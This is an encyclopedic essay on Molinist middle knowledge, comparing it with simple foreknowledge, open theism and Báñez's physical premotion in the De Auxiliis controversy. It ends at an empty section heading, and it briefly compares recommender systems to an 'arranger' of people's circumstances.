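# Molinist middle knowledge and governing people by predicting and arranging their circumstances

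## Providence, foreknowledge and free will: the ideas needed

Molinism is a theory in philosophical theology about how God could govern a world of free creatures without forcing any of them. It is named after Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit, who held that God knows what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation. He called this middle knowledge. A God who has it can decide which situations come about and leave the choices to the people in them.

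In theology, providence is God's government of the world towards chosen ends. Molina's theory addresses the old problem of how God can plan every event and be sure the plan will succeed if people are free. In the New Testament, Jesus foretells that Peter will deny him three times. If the denials are part of God's plan and Peter is free, it seems that he could stay loyal and spoil the plan. If God makes sure that he does not, it is hard to see how Peter is still free.

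### Determinism and two ideas of freedom

Much depends on what "free" means. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004), a telephone will ring at nine tomorrow morning, and Ruth will answer it.

Causal determinism is the thesis that the state of the world in the distant past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. If determinism is true, conditions long before Ruth's birth guaranteed that she would pick up the receiver.

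Libertarian freedom (no relation to the political doctrine) rules this out. Ruth has it only if earlier causes do not determine her choice and she could let the telephone ring. Even if everything up to the moment of choice were exactly the same, including her mood and her reasons, she could still go either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) separates two worries that lead people to require this kind of freedom. The first is that a free agent needs alternatives, and determinism leaves her only one possible course of action. The second is that a free agent must be the ultimate source of her acts. Lifting the receiver is something Ruth does, whereas her heartbeat merely happens to her. But if a chain of sufficient causes runs back through her to a time before she existed, she is not the ultimate source of lifting the receiver either.

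Compatibilists reply that a choice can be free and blameworthy even if earlier causes determined it. Ruth wanted to answer, nothing stood in her way, and she answered. For Thomas Hobbes, freedom was just this, finding "no stop" in doing what one has the will to do. Later compatibilists tried to preserve the idea that Ruth could have done otherwise by taking it to mean that she would have let it ring if she had wanted to. That can be true in a deterministic world, but it fails as an account of ability, as the standard counterexample shows. Danielle has a psychological condition that makes her incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily takes the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, but she was not able to pick it up, because she could not want to. So what someone would do under other conditions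 does not by itself show what that person is able to do. Many compatibilists have since given up the demand for alternatives and looked for freedom in how the act came about.

Molinism assumes libertarian freedom, which is a minority view. In PhilPapers' 2020 *Survey Results*, about 59% of the philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19% libertarianism and 11% the view that there is no free will. These figures contradict the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge*, which says that most philosophers are libertarians. Compatibilists have less need of Molina's theory, since God could determine Ruth's act and she might still do it freely. But they have their own reasons to care whether somebody else arranged the causes of her act.

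### The puzzle about foreknowledge

Foreknowledge raises a problem for free will even if nobody uses it to plan anything. Suppose God, who cannot be mistaken, believed yesterday that Ruth will answer at nine tomorrow. Nobody now has any choice about what God believed yesterday, because the past is fixed. But God's belief guarantees that Ruth will answer, so nobody, including Ruth, has any choice about whether she does. She cannot do otherwise, and if freedom requires that she could, she will not answer freely. Philosophers call this the argument for theological fatalism.

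The puzzle depends on the words "no possibility of error". Ruth's sister may know, in the everyday sense, that Ruth will answer, but this raises no puzzle because the sister's belief could still have turned out false. The same is true of a statistical program's forecast, however good its record.

Philosophers widely agree that the argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep both infallible foreknowledge and libertarian freedom has to reject a premise. Boethius, in the sixth century, held that God is outside time and therefore believed nothing *yesterday*. William of Ockham denied that God's past beliefs are fixed in the way ordinary past events are. Others deny that freedom needs alternatives, pointing out that God's foreknowledge plays no part in causing Ruth's act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges middle knowledge neither necessary nor sufficient for escaping the argument.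 A Molinist can describe how God comes to know that Ruth will answer, but must still explain which premise is false. Unlike its rivals, Molina's theory also offers an account of God's control.

### Four positions on providence

Theological determinists hold that God determines every event, including human choices. On this view, God's plan cannot fail. Determinists who also think people are free usually mean free in the compatibilist sense.

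Defenders of simple foreknowledge hold that people have libertarian freedom and that God sees the whole of the actual future. On this view, God does not know what people would have done in situations that never arise.

Open theists hold that God made a world with an open future, takes risks in it, and does not know in advance how free choices will turn out. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Open Theism*, they admit that this puts them at odds with most of the Christian tradition.

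Molinists hold that God knows beforehand what anyone would freely choose in any circumstances, and plans every detail of history by deciding the circumstances, without determining anyone's free choices.

Simple foreknowledge, which is knowledge of what will actually happen, would not give God the control that Molinists attribute to him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Determinism* illustrates the point with a story from the first book of Samuel. David, hiding in the town of Keilah, asks God whether King Saul will come for him there and whether the townsmen will hand him over. God answers yes to both, so David leaves, and neither event happens. David had therefore learned what would happen if he stayed, rather than what would actually happen, and this was what he needed to know. The philosopher William Hasker argues more generally that foreknowledge comes too late to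 guide a decision about what to create, since it already includes the results of that decision. David Hunt disagrees, and has described cases in which foreknowledge alone would let God secure results that God could not otherwise secure. Even if Hunt is right, foreknowledge would help God less consistently than middle knowledge would.

Molinists and open theists also disagree about whether God needs that much control. Thomas Flint, a leading modern Molinist, imagines a parent choosing between two options. In the first, the child may struggle and seem to be in danger, but the parent knows for certain that she will freely grow into a good and happy adult. In the second, the parent can only hope for this. Flint thinks it would be almost absurd to prefer the second. Open theists can agree but reply that real parents never have the first option, and that perhaps God does not either. The analogy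 shows at most that certainty is better when it is available, and whether it is available to God depends on whether there are truths of the kind Molina supposed.

Rhoda (2013), in *Open Theism and Other Models of Divine Providence*, calls providence "meticulous" when God ordains every detail of creation, and classes both theological determinism and Molinism as meticulous. Both views must accept that God ordained every betrayal and murder, presumably for some greater good, whereas open theists don't have to accept this because they believe God exercises only "general" providence.

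### What would happen and what might

Middle knowledge is knowledge of conditionals of the form "if it were that *p*, it would be that *q*", such as "if the telephone were to ring at nine, Ruth would answer". Philosophers call these conditionals counterfactuals and write them *p* > *q*. The name is slightly misleading because *p* need not be false (the telephone may well ring at nine).

Philosophers commonly use possible worlds to say when such a sentence is true. A possible world is a complete way things could be, including every star and every telephone call from the beginning of history to the end. The actual world is one possible world. A statement is necessary if it is true in all possible worlds and possible if it is true in at least one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* explains. On the account that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed around 1970,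 *p* > *q* is true when *q* is true in all the worlds closest to the actual one in which *p* is true, where "closest" means, roughly, most similar. (Lewis's own version also covers the case in which worlds get closer and closer without end.) For example, a match that nobody ever strikes would have lit if someone had struck it, because it lights in the worlds most like ours where someone strikes it, where the air also contains oxygen.

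Adding a detail to the first clause of such a conditional can reverse the outcome. A match that would have lit if struck would not have lit if struck in a room without oxygen. Likewise, Ruth might be someone who would answer at nine, but not if her hands were covered in paint. Anyone planning with such conditionals must therefore know what she would do in a situation specified in every detail that could make a difference.

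The harder problem concerns the word "might". Many philosophers hold that "if *p*, it might be that *q*" means the same as "it is not true that if *p*, it would be that not-*q*". On that view, "Ruth would answer" and "Ruth might not answer" contradict each other when said of the same situation. If, as libertarians hold about free choices, nothing beforehand settles whether Ruth answers, it is natural to say that she might not. Then it is false that she would, and there is no truth here for God to know.

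Alan Hájek makes an argument of this form outside theology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives one of his examples. "If I were in my office, I would breathe normally" seems plainly true, but quantum mechanics allows a minute chance that all the air in the office would tunnel outside, so it seems that I might not breathe normally. Hájek concludes that most ordinary counterfactuals are false. Karen Lewis answers that in ordinary talk we properly ignore such remote possibilities. Her reply is of little use to the Molinist, because the possibility that Ruth lets the telephone ring is not remote. Orri Stefánsson holds instead that "would" and "might not" can both be true, and that the second only stops us from *knowing* the first. His view is closer to what a Molinist wants, but it requires facts about what would happen that rest on nothing further, and other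 philosophers find these hard to accept.

Conditionals can also have probabilities. If a fair coin is never flipped, most people say there is a 50% chance that it would have landed heads if someone had flipped it. A forecaster who reports that Ruth would very probably answer is making this weaker kind of claim, and need not assume that there is any fact about what she would certainly do.

### An arranger

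The structure of Molina's theory can also apply to agents other than God. Here, an arranger is any agent that gets others to act by choosing their circumstances based on what it predicts they will do. In the pure case, the arranger knows what each person would do in each situation and controls which situations arise, but does not interfere with the choice itself. It makes no threats and does not tamper with anyone's brain.

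Suppose an arranger wants Ruth out of her garden at nine. It knows that she would go indoors if the telephone rang, so it calls her, and she goes in. In Rhoda's terms, the arranger's action is *counterfactually* sufficient for Ruth's without being *causally* sufficient. Given the truth about what she would do, the call ensures that she goes in, but it does not determine her to do so. If Ruth would not leave the garden in any situation the arranger can bring about, the arranger cannot get her to leave by this method. Rhoda counts this as a real constraint on the Molinist God, who does not control which conditionals about what people would do are true.

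For most of its history the pure case interested mainly theologians. Human schemers have always done something like it, but with poor knowledge of other people and little control over their surroundings. Software has changed this. A system that recommends videos or places advertisements estimates how a particular person will respond to each of many items, then chooses which ones to show them, and it can do this for millions of people. Almost nobody has written about Molinism and AI together, so the comparison rests on this structural similarity and has to allow for the differences. Unlike God, who has certainty and controls a whole world, the system has only estimates and controls only a screen. It may also affect the choice itself, since what people see can change what they want. The worry about having one's circumstances arranged still applies, but the fatalist puzzle does not, because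 the system can be wrong.

That worry contains two questions, whether the steered person is free and whether that person is wronged. Answering one does not settle the other. If the arranger who telephones Ruth is a burglar's accomplice, she may answer as freely as she has answered any call, but the accomplice has still wronged her. If Ruth is sleepwalking towards the stairs and her sister gently turns her back to bed, Ruth is not acting freely, but her sister has not wronged her.

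## How middle knowledge is supposed to give control without force

Molina set out his theory in the *Concordia* ("agreement"), first published in 1588. He wanted to show that human freedom is compatible with God's grace, foreknowledge and providence. The classic definition of middle knowledge is in disputation 52 of part IV (2018 German edition, *Göttlicher Plan und menschliche Freiheit*). Molina describes a knowledge by which God sees what each free will would freely do if it were placed in any of infinitely many orders of things. He adds that the will could do the opposite if it wanted to. The idea may not have been his alone. *Middle Knowledge in the Middle of the 17th Century* (Andersen, 2023) traces it to Jesuit teaching in Portugal in the 1560s, and the Jesuit Pedro da Fonseca claimed to have had it first.

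### The order of God's knowledge

Molina describes God's knowledge in stages that are ordered by explanation, not by time. He held that God exists outside time, so there was never a time when God had surveyed the options but not yet decided. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to arithmetic, where knowing that one plus one equals two depends on understanding what "one", "plus" and "two" mean, even for a mind that has always known both.

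Natural knowledge, which comes first, is God's knowledge of all necessary truths, such as those of logic and mathematics. It includes everything that is possible, because Molina thought that whatever is possible is necessarily possible. So God knows that Ruth could answer the telephone at nine and that she could let it ring. God also knows how any deterministic world would unfold, since its laws and starting conditions allow only one outcome. But natural knowledge does not include which of the two things Ruth would freely do, because neither is necessary. God has no control over the truths known at this stage, and could not make one plus one equal three.

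Middle knowledge comes second. It covers the counterfactuals of freedom for every possible person, including those who never exist, in every situation where that person might have to choose. These truths are contingent. Perhaps Ruth would answer the telephone, but it could have been true that she would let it ring. Yet God does not control these truths, any more than God controls arithmetic. Molina added this combination of contingency and independence from God's will to the older theology, and most of his critics attack it.

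God then decides to create, choosing which people will exist and which situations will arise, and so which possible world becomes actual. This decision is free, so God could have chosen differently or created nothing.

Free knowledge, which comes last, is God's knowledge of what actually exists and happens, for instance that the telephone rings and Ruth answers. Its content is contingent, and God controls it, within limits, by deciding what to create. God can keep Ruth from answering by preventing the call, but if it is true that she would answer if called, God cannot bring it about that the call comes and she freely ignores it.

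| Stage | What it covers | Necessary or contingent? | Does God control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural knowledge | What must be and what could be | Necessary | No |
| Middle knowledge | What each possible person would freely do in each situation | Contingent | No |
| Decision to create | Which people and situations there will be | Contingent | Yes |
| Free knowledge | What actually exists and happens | Contingent | Yes, within the limits that middle knowledge sets |

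This order explains Hasker's complaint that simple foreknowledge comes too late for planning. Knowledge of what will actually happen belongs to the last stage, after the decision it would have to guide. Fischer (2009), in *More on Molinism*, accepts that middle knowledge is better suited to planning and calls it an elegant model of providence. But he denies that it also answers the argument for theological fatalism, because saying that God knows in advance what Ruth would do *while free to do otherwise* assumes what the fatalist disputes. Christoph Jäger, who wrote the introduction to the German edition, concedes that middle knowledge alone doesn't answer the argument, but points out that Molina also spent hundreds of pages on the fatalist arguments.

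### How God could know what people would do

Nothing in Ruth's character, reasons or surroundings determines whether she answers, so it is not obvious how even a perfect mind could know what she would do. Molina's explanation is now called supercomprehension. According to Molina, God's intellect infinitely surpasses every created will, so God grasps each will in an "infinitely more eminent way than that in which it is knowable". Fully comprehending Ruth in the ordinary sense would mean knowing everything she *could* do, and God's deeper grasp of her is supposed to reveal what she *would* do as well.

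The extra depth does not obviously help. If God could read the answer from something in Ruth, that thing would seem to settle her choice beforehand, and the choice would then not be free in the libertarian sense. Flint, a Molinist himself, calls the doctrine "murky and unhelpful". Yishai Cohen, in *Counterfactuals of Divine Freedom*, writes that he cannot see why anyone would have to surpass a person infinitely to know such things about her. Molinists have never settled the matter, and Freddoso (1998), in *Molinism*, lists the ground of middle knowledge among the points on which they differ. They can give up supercomprehension and say simply that an omniscient being knows every truth, but they must still explain what makes these particular truths true, which is the most disputed question about the theory.

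Molina relied on the Bible for the claim that God has this sort of knowledge. One passage he used is the story of Keilah, in which God tells David what Saul and the townsmen would do if he stayed there. In the other, from the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus rebukes the towns of Chorazin and Bethsaida for not repenting after he worked miracles there, and says that Tyre and Sidon would have repented long ago if they had seen the same miracles. If repentance is a free act, Jesus is stating a counterfactual of freedom about people who were never in the situation.

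The passages support less than Molina needed. A reader can take God's answer to David as a report of what Saul and the townsmen already intended to do, and the remark about Tyre and Sidon as an exaggerated rebuke. Even read literally, neither passage shows that God's knowledge comes *before* the decision to create. Molina's Dominican opponents, led by Domingo Báñez, could therefore accept both passages and hold that God knows such things through God's own decrees. The second passage is also awkward for a Molinist because it implies that God knew which circumstances would have brought two cities to repentance and did not arrange them. A Molinist would naturally reply that the miracles would have changed much else in later history, and that God had to choose among whole histories.

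### Causing an act and arranging for it

Alvin Plantinga, who revived Molina's ideas in the 1970s, at first without knowing they were Molina's, distinguished two ways God can bring something about. God strongly actualizes an event by causing it. God weakly actualizes a free act by placing someone in circumstances where that person will freely perform it. If God makes the telephone ring because Ruth would answer, God strongly actualizes the ringing and weakly actualizes the answering.

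God could also cause Ruth's arm to lift the receiver, but then the lifting would not be her free act. So even an omnipotent God can obtain free acts only by weak actualization, and this works only if there is some situation in which the person would do what God wants. Molina still thought that every created act needs God's general cooperation, which the creature's will directs towards one result or another. He also distinguished what God's providence intends from what it merely permits.

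The method requires that God's description of a situation include everything that bears on the choice but leave out the counterfactual itself. Cohen's example is Roy, who would freely order pizza if he were in a certain restaurant. If "being in the restaurant" included the fact that he would order pizza there, then being in the restaurant would logically guarantee the order, and he could not order spaghetti instead.

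### Two people and sixteen worlds

A small model shows how much control this gives. Suppose that only two people, Anna and Ben, ever make a free choice. Each has to answer one question, in private or in public, and either lies or tells the truth. Four outcomes are possible for each person (telling the truth in private, lying in private, telling the truth in public, or lying in public), so there are 16 possible worlds. God knows all 16 by natural knowledge.

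Middle knowledge adds a list of what each person would do. Suppose that each person's act depends only on their own situation, and that the list is as follows.

| | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Anna would | tell the truth | lie |
| Ben would | lie | tell the truth |

God now has only two things to decide, where Anna answers and where Ben does. That gives four options, and each leads to exactly one world:

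- If both answer in private, Anna tells the truth and Ben lies.
- If Anna answers in private and Ben in public, both tell the truth.
- If Anna answers in public and Ben in private, both lie.
- If both answer in public, Anna lies and Ben tells the truth.

These four worlds are the feasible ones, though the other 12 are still possible. Anna is able to tell the truth in public, and her doing so involves no contradiction. But God cannot bring about a world in which she freely does so, because if God put her in that situation, she would lie.

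This list gives God complete control over their conduct, in the sense that God can bring about any combination of lying and honesty. If God wants both to tell the truth, God has Anna answer in private and Ben in public, and the result is certain even though nobody has forced either of them.

If one entry changes so that Anna would lie in private too, there are still four feasible worlds, because there are still four ways to assign the situations. But Anna lies in all of them. She tells the truth in eight of the 16 possible worlds, and God can no longer bring about any of those eight. God can still decide whether Ben lies. God could prevent Anna's lie by not creating her, by sparing her the question or by moving her lips, but she would not freely tell the truth in any of these cases.

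God can choose among the situations but cannot change one list into the other. Flint's general definition has the same structure, since a world is feasible if the counterfactuals of freedom that are in fact true are also true in that world. The set of possible worlds never varies, but which of them are feasible depends on the list.

### Transworld depravity

Each of the table's four entries has two possible values, so there are 16 lists God might have faced. God can obtain two truthful people only on the nine lists where each person would be truthful in at least one situation. On one of the other seven, every entry is "lie", so every feasible world contains two lies.

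Plantinga used a case like this last one, on the scale of all possible people, to answer an old argument against the existence of God. Critics argue that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would have created people who always freely do what is right. Such people are possible, yet the world contains wrongdoing, so the critics conclude that there is no such God. In *The Nature of Necessity* (1974), Plantinga replied that what is possible may not be feasible. Roughly, a person suffers from transworld depravity if she would do something wrong at least once in whatever circumstances God created her, provided she was free to choose between right and wrong. Plantinga argued that every possible person might have this defect. God could then have a world with moral freedom only by accepting some wrongdoing, and might be justified in doing so. Plantinga claimed only that the actual list could have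 been like this, which was all he needed to show that God and evil are logically compatible.

But perhaps not every list is possible. Alexander Pruss, in *A counterexample to Plantinga's Free Will Defense*, imagines that Eve must choose between eating an apple and dancing a jig, and that God can forbid either one. She has some desire to obey God and none to disobey. Suppose she would eat the apple even if God forbade it. Then she would surely eat it if God forbade the jig instead, since she would have the same reasons to eat it and one less reason not to. So God can forbid the jig, and she will obey. If she would not eat a forbidden apple, God can forbid the apple, and again she will obey. Either way, there is a feasible world in which Eve is free to do wrong and does not. Pruss extends this to any number of people by letting God choose a suitable prohibition for each.

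The argument depends on the principle that someone who would do a thing in one situation would also do it in another where the reasons for it are at least as strong, the reasons against it are no stronger, and the balance has shifted in its favour. Plantinga relied on a similar thought when he said that a mayor who took a bribe of $35,000 would also have taken $36,000. Pruss thinks this is part of what it means to act for a reason. Many libertarians reject the principle, because if reasons never determine a choice, Eve might choose differently in the second situation, however good her reasons. Pruss then falls back on a weaker version, on which she would *probably* make the same choice. This is plausible, but it does not refute Plantinga, who needs only a possibility, however improbable.

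### Whether the list could leave God too little to choose

Rubio (2024), in *Still Another Anti-Molinist Argument*, grants Molinists their counterfactuals and asks what would happen if these left God with hardly any feasible worlds, or with worlds that hardly differed from one another. He calls this providential collapse. It differs from a case Plantinga had already considered, in which every feasible world is very bad and, Molinists answer, God would create nothing. In one version of Rubio's case, each possible person would live one particular life if God created that person at all. God could choose only whom to create, and would often have to create people together. If Smith's life would include a conversation with Jones, for example, God could not create Smith without Jones. In a more extreme version, the counterfactuals settle who exists and what they do, so God might have infinitely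 many worlds to choose from but would control only such matters as the number of stars.

Such a list would contain counterfactuals whose first clause gives almost no detail about the circumstances. Suppose it were true, before God decided anything, that if God existed, Eve would eat the apple. God does exist, so Eve and the apple would have to exist, Eve would have to eat it, and God could not prevent any of this. Rubio's argument starts from two assumptions. The first is that for every person, situation and possible act, either the person would do the act in that situation or would not. The second is Stalnaker's logic of counterfactuals. If a "situation" may be as minimal as one plus one equalling two, then for any act, it is true either that Eve would do it in that situation or that she would not. Since one plus one equals two in every world, Eve's conduct would be the same in every world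 that God could create with her in it.

Molinists can reply by insisting on full descriptions. Flint requires that the first clause of a counterfactual include all the earlier and simultaneous causal activity in the world. The two-person model already meets the spirit of this requirement, since every entry concerns a situation that God can bring about or withhold. Rubio answers that even with this requirement, logic does not rule out a list that confines God to worlds very like the actual one, though he admits he cannot prove that such a list is possible. The Molinist's argument seems stronger here. If each complete situation that God can produce has a true counterfactual about it, then every starting point open to God leads to a feasible world, and God has at least as many worlds to choose from as there are starting points. But this does not guarantee that people would behave differently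 in those worlds. On the list with four lies, for example, Anna and Ben lie wherever God places them.

The other solution is to weaken the logic, for example by denying that one of "Eve would" and "Eve would not" must always be true. Plantinga proposed this in correspondence with Rubio. It blocks the derivation but creates the opposite risk, that too few claims about what people would do are true. In the worst case, it would be false of everyone, in every situation, both that they would act in a certain way and that they would not, and God would have to create without the guidance middle knowledge was meant to provide.

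Rubio concludes that God's ability to govern depends on getting a suitable list, and that this conflicts with the traditional doctrine of aseity, according to which God depends on nothing else for any important attribute. A Molinist can reply that, if the first clauses are full enough, God always has at least one choice, whether to create at all. Rubio thinks this is very little providence, and that God might find a world without creatures disappointing. A Molinist can more candidly accept the dependence. Anyone who says that God does not control what free creatures would do already accepts that God's plans depend on something God did not choose, and Rubio's cases show how extensive that dependence could be. This is a serious problem for those who hold the traditional doctrine in full, but it does not make the theory inconsistent.

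### Whether such a God could deliberate

Even with a helpful list, God has to choose a world, and Cohen argues that the Molinist God could not deliberate about which one. His argument concerns counterfactuals about God's own choices, such as "if this list were true, God would freely create the world in which Anna and Ben both tell the truth". Molina denied that God knows these counterfactuals before deciding, because he thought God would then be unable to choose otherwise.

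Cohen replies that a Molinist is not entitled to that reason. Molinists hold that Anna would tell the truth in private, that this is true independently of any act of her will, and that she is still free to lie there. If such a truth leaves Anna free, a similar truth about God should leave God free, unless God and creatures differ in some relevant way. Without such a difference, the truths about God's choices must also hold before God decides. God would then know the list, would know what God would do given that list, and could infer which world God was going to create. But nobody can rationally deliberate about whether to do something while already certain of doing it. Cohen imagines someone who has to press a button at an exact moment to save a friend's life, though doing so will cause some pain, and who has no doubt that he will press it. He can review his reasons for pressing it, but whether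 to press it is no longer an open question for him.

Molina did distinguish God from creatures, holding that God's intellect infinitely surpasses Anna's will but not God's own will, so God can supercomprehend her choices but not God's own. Cohen objects that this concerns only what God *knows* at each stage, whereas his claim is about what is *true*. He is right, but his conclusion about deliberation also requires that God know the truth in question. If supercomprehension worked as Molina describes, God would not be certain of God's own choice beforehand and could deliberate, though there would then be a truth that God did not know at that stage. The weakness of this reply is that it depends on a doctrine that even Flint finds murky.

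A Molinist might say instead that the trouble comes only from knowing one's *own* future choices. Cohen answers that God could then take away people's freedom merely by handing them a book describing what they were going to do, which Molinists should be reluctant to accept. Francisco Suárez, a Jesuit contemporary of Molina's, by contrast accepted that there are truths about God's choices before God chooses.

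Molinists may also deny that God needs to deliberate, since an omniscient being sees at once which world is best. Cohen points out that there may be no best feasible world. Several might tie for best, every good world might have a better one, or their values might not be comparable. God would then have to choose one without a decisive reason, and weighing the reasons could still play a part in that choice, even if God already knew them all. Cohen concedes that philosophers disagree about how much it would matter if God could not deliberate. God would have the same control, since having Anna answer in private and Ben in public would still produce two truthful people. But it would be harder to describe God as having considered the alternatives and chosen this one.

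## The rival account: physical premotion and the De Auxiliis controversy

Molina, a Jesuit, and his main opponents, most of them Dominicans, agreed about how completely God governs. According to Freddoso (2013), in *Introduction to the Problem of Free Will and Divine Causality*, both orders believed that God plans every event, either intending it or knowingly permitting it, and knows what people would do in situations that never arise. They disagreed about how God knows this and how God gets free creatures to act. Historians call the quarrel the De Auxiliis controversy, after the "helps" (*auxilia*) that God gives to the human will.

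### Acting with the will and acting on it

Both orders also accepted divine concurrence, the doctrine that God not only creates and preserves creatures but also takes a direct part in everything they do. When a fire heats water, God and the fire produce the heat together in a single action. Molina defends this doctrine against two extremes in part II of his book, which Juan Antonio Hevia Echevarría translated into Spanish as *Concordia del libre arbitrio* (2007). Gabriel Biel had held that God alone produces the heat and that the fire is only the occasion for it. Molina answers that this contradicts experience and, if it applies to the will, destroys freedom, since our choices would be God's acts and not ours. Durandus, at the other extreme, had held that God gives the fire its power, preserves it and does nothing more. Against him Molina cites the biblical story of three young men who stood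 unharmed in a furnace in Babylon. Molina holds that God did not cooperate with the fire, whereas on Durandus's account God would have had to shield the men from the flames.

For Molina, God and Ruth are each a partial cause of her answering, like two people on opposite banks of a channel who pull one boat with separate ropes. God works on the act and not on the will that produces it (Torrijos 2022, *De Auxiliis Controversy*), so Ruth's will settles which act they produce. Although a pickaxe cannot cut until somebody swings it, a fire heats water without first undergoing any change, and Molina admitted that he could not see what further push a creature was supposed to need.

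Domingo Báñez, who held the most prestigious chair of theology at Salamanca, taught that God acts on the will itself. Ruth's will can pass from being able to act to acting only if God moves it. Báñez's followers, who called themselves Thomists after Thomas Aquinas, named this motion physical premotion. "Physical" means that God really causes the will to move, whereas a "moral" influence works through means such as advice, commands and promises. "Pre" means that God's motion comes before the will's act in the order of causes, though not in time.

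Báñez compared this to someone pulling a chain. The hand moves the first link, which moves the second, and the last link would not move if the hand did not. He thought the Jesuits' God was more like someone who loads a crossbow and hands it to another person, who then decides whether to shoot. Vilarroig Martín (2019) describes both images in *El desencuentro entre Suárez y Báñez en torno a la polémica*. For Báñez, God and Ruth are each a total cause of her act, meaning that each causes the whole of it, but she is a subordinate cause. Marschler (2016), in *Providence, predestination, and grace in early modern catholic theology*, quotes Báñez's collaborator Diego Álvarez, who wrote that to predetermine the will is simply to cause it to determine itself.

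The Dominicans therefore saw no need for middle knowledge, since God can know what Ruth will do, or would have done elsewhere, by knowing what God moves her to do or would have moved her to do. Premotion also gives God more control. If Anna would lie in both situations, Molina's God cannot get her to tell the truth freely, but Báñez's God can move her to tell it, and Báñez would say that she does so freely.

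Neither side found a good analogy. Freddoso compares Molina's concurrence to two men lifting a refrigerator that neither could lift alone, and gives the Dominican reply that God, unlike either man, has enough power to do the job alone. The chain is also a poor model of a free agent, because a link cannot decline to move.

### Sufficient and efficacious grace

The quarrel was mostly about salvation. In 1547 the Council of Trent had taught, against Luther and Calvin, that people can do nothing to deserve heaven without grace, which is God's free help, and that they must also freely cooperate with it. Theologians called grace sufficient if it made a good act possible, and efficacious if the act followed.

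Molina thought that the same grace could be efficacious in one person and merely sufficient in another. Suppose that Anna and Ben receive exactly the same help and only Anna consents. The grace is efficacious in her and merely sufficient in him because of her consent, which God knew beforehand that she would give. Báñez thought that sufficient and efficacious grace were two different kinds of help. Sufficient grace makes a person able to act and shows the intellect what is good, while efficacious grace brings about the act itself. On this view, if Anna converts and Ben does not, God has given her help that Ben did not receive.

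The Dominicans objected that Molina attributed Anna's conversion to her own free will. Francisco Suárez, a leading Jesuit theologian, replied that salvation does not happen without her consent, but that this does not make it her own achievement. The Jesuits objected in turn that Báñez's sufficient grace is not sufficient for anything, because Ben has the power to convert but only God can put that power into action, and God does not. Marschler also sees a difficulty here, describing the potential in such grace as real but unattainable from the human side. He notes that later Thomists moderated the doctrine.

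### Whether a person whom God moves can be free

Báñez defended freedom by distinguishing two kinds of necessity. It is necessarily true that if Peter is sitting, he is sitting. Theologians call this a necessity of the consequence, because the whole conditional is necessary. It does not follow that his sitting is itself necessary, since he could have been standing. That would be a necessity of the consequent, the part of the conditional after "if Peter is sitting."

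Let M stand for "God moves Ruth to answer", A for "Ruth answers" and □ for "necessarily". Báñez accepts

□(M → A)

but denies

M → □A.

So Ruth keeps her power not to answer even while God is moving her to answer. But she cannot use that power while he is moving her, just as Peter cannot stand while he is sitting.

The logic is correct, but it does not show that Ruth is free. A causal determinist can use the same distinction. It is necessary that if the past and the laws of nature are as they are, Ruth answers, but her answering is not necessary in itself, because the past or the laws could have been different. This does not satisfy libertarians, because Ruth has no control over the past or the laws. Peter's case seems harmless only because it is up to him whether he sits, whereas it is not up to Ruth whether God moves her.

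Báñez therefore also needed a different idea of freedom. Molina defined a free agent as one who, when everything required for acting is in place, can still act or not act. Báñez placed the source of freedom in judgement. No limited good compels the will, and Ruth chooses freely when her intellect sees that answering is worthwhile but not something she is bound to want. He thought God's motion makes her more free, not less, because it also opens her intellect to the fact that none of her options compels her.

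Freddoso points out that, leaving God aside, both orders were libertarians, since neither thought that anything in the created world determines Ruth's choice. They disagreed about whether God's motion is one of the things "required for acting". If it is, Ruth does not meet Molina's definition of freedom, because she cannot both receive the motion and refuse. The Dominicans replied that God is not another cause competing with Ruth, and can determine both that she acts and that she acts freely.

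That reply applies only to God. Álvarez held that even angels and demons can influence a human will only from outside. A surgeon who made Ruth lift the receiver by stimulating her brain could not argue that, since God can cause free acts, he too had caused her to lift it freely.

Rooney, himself a Dominican, asks in *Banez's Big Problem* what makes it true that a person whom God moves, or declines to move, could have done otherwise. Réginald Garrigou-Lagrange, a twentieth-century Thomist, answered that God refuses efficacious grace only to those who resist sufficient grace. But he also held that everyone who lacks efficacious grace resists. On this account, a person lacks efficacious grace because he resists, and resists because he lacks it.

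To escape the circle, God would need to know how Ben would respond to sufficient grace alone *before* deciding whether to give him more. That would be knowledge of a counterfactual of freedom, which the theory was supposed to do without. Taylor O'Neil, who defends Garrigou-Lagrange, argues that God merely refrains from giving Ben something God does not owe him. Rooney replies that if God's decision makes it true that Ben will sin, there is no clear difference between permitting the sin and causing it. He thinks non-compatibilist versions of Báñez's theory may be able to solve the problem.

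### What each account does with sin

Suárez objected in a short memorial in 1594 that if God moves every will to every act, God seems to move people to sin. The Dominicans answered by distinguishing the matter of a sin from its form. When Anna lies, God moves her to the action, which contains some good, but not to the disobedience that makes it a sin. Suárez wrote that Calvinists laughed at this distinction, and Báñez replied that it pained him to see a theologian cite Calvin's laughter against something so ancient and necessary. The Jesuit objection remains serious, because if God fixes the action in every detail, and the action is disobedient in that situation, it is hard to see how God avoids fixing the disobedience too.

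Molina's God also takes part in Anna's lie, because God concurs with every act. But he offers a general cooperation, which Anna turns into a lie and could have turned to something else. Freddoso imagines the Dominicans telling the Jesuits that on this issue they are "basically in the same position", since both trace the defect in the act to the creature. That is fair on that point, but the two accounts differ about what God could have done instead. Báñez's God could have secured Anna's honesty in the same circumstances by giving her efficacious grace, whereas Molina's God could have secured it only if there was some situation in which she would freely be honest.

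Molina's God therefore has an excuse in some, but not all, of the cases where Báñez's God has none. O'Neil observes that if Judas would have stayed loyal in other circumstances, the Molinist God knew this and still put him where he would betray Jesus. Whether that makes God to blame is a separate question, which also arises for anyone who arranges other people's circumstances.

According to Báñez, God helps some people effectively and not others to show his mercy in the first group and his justice in the second. Molina called this cruel, but admitted he could not say why God had chosen an order of things in which one person would consent and another would not.

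### Giving grace at the right moment

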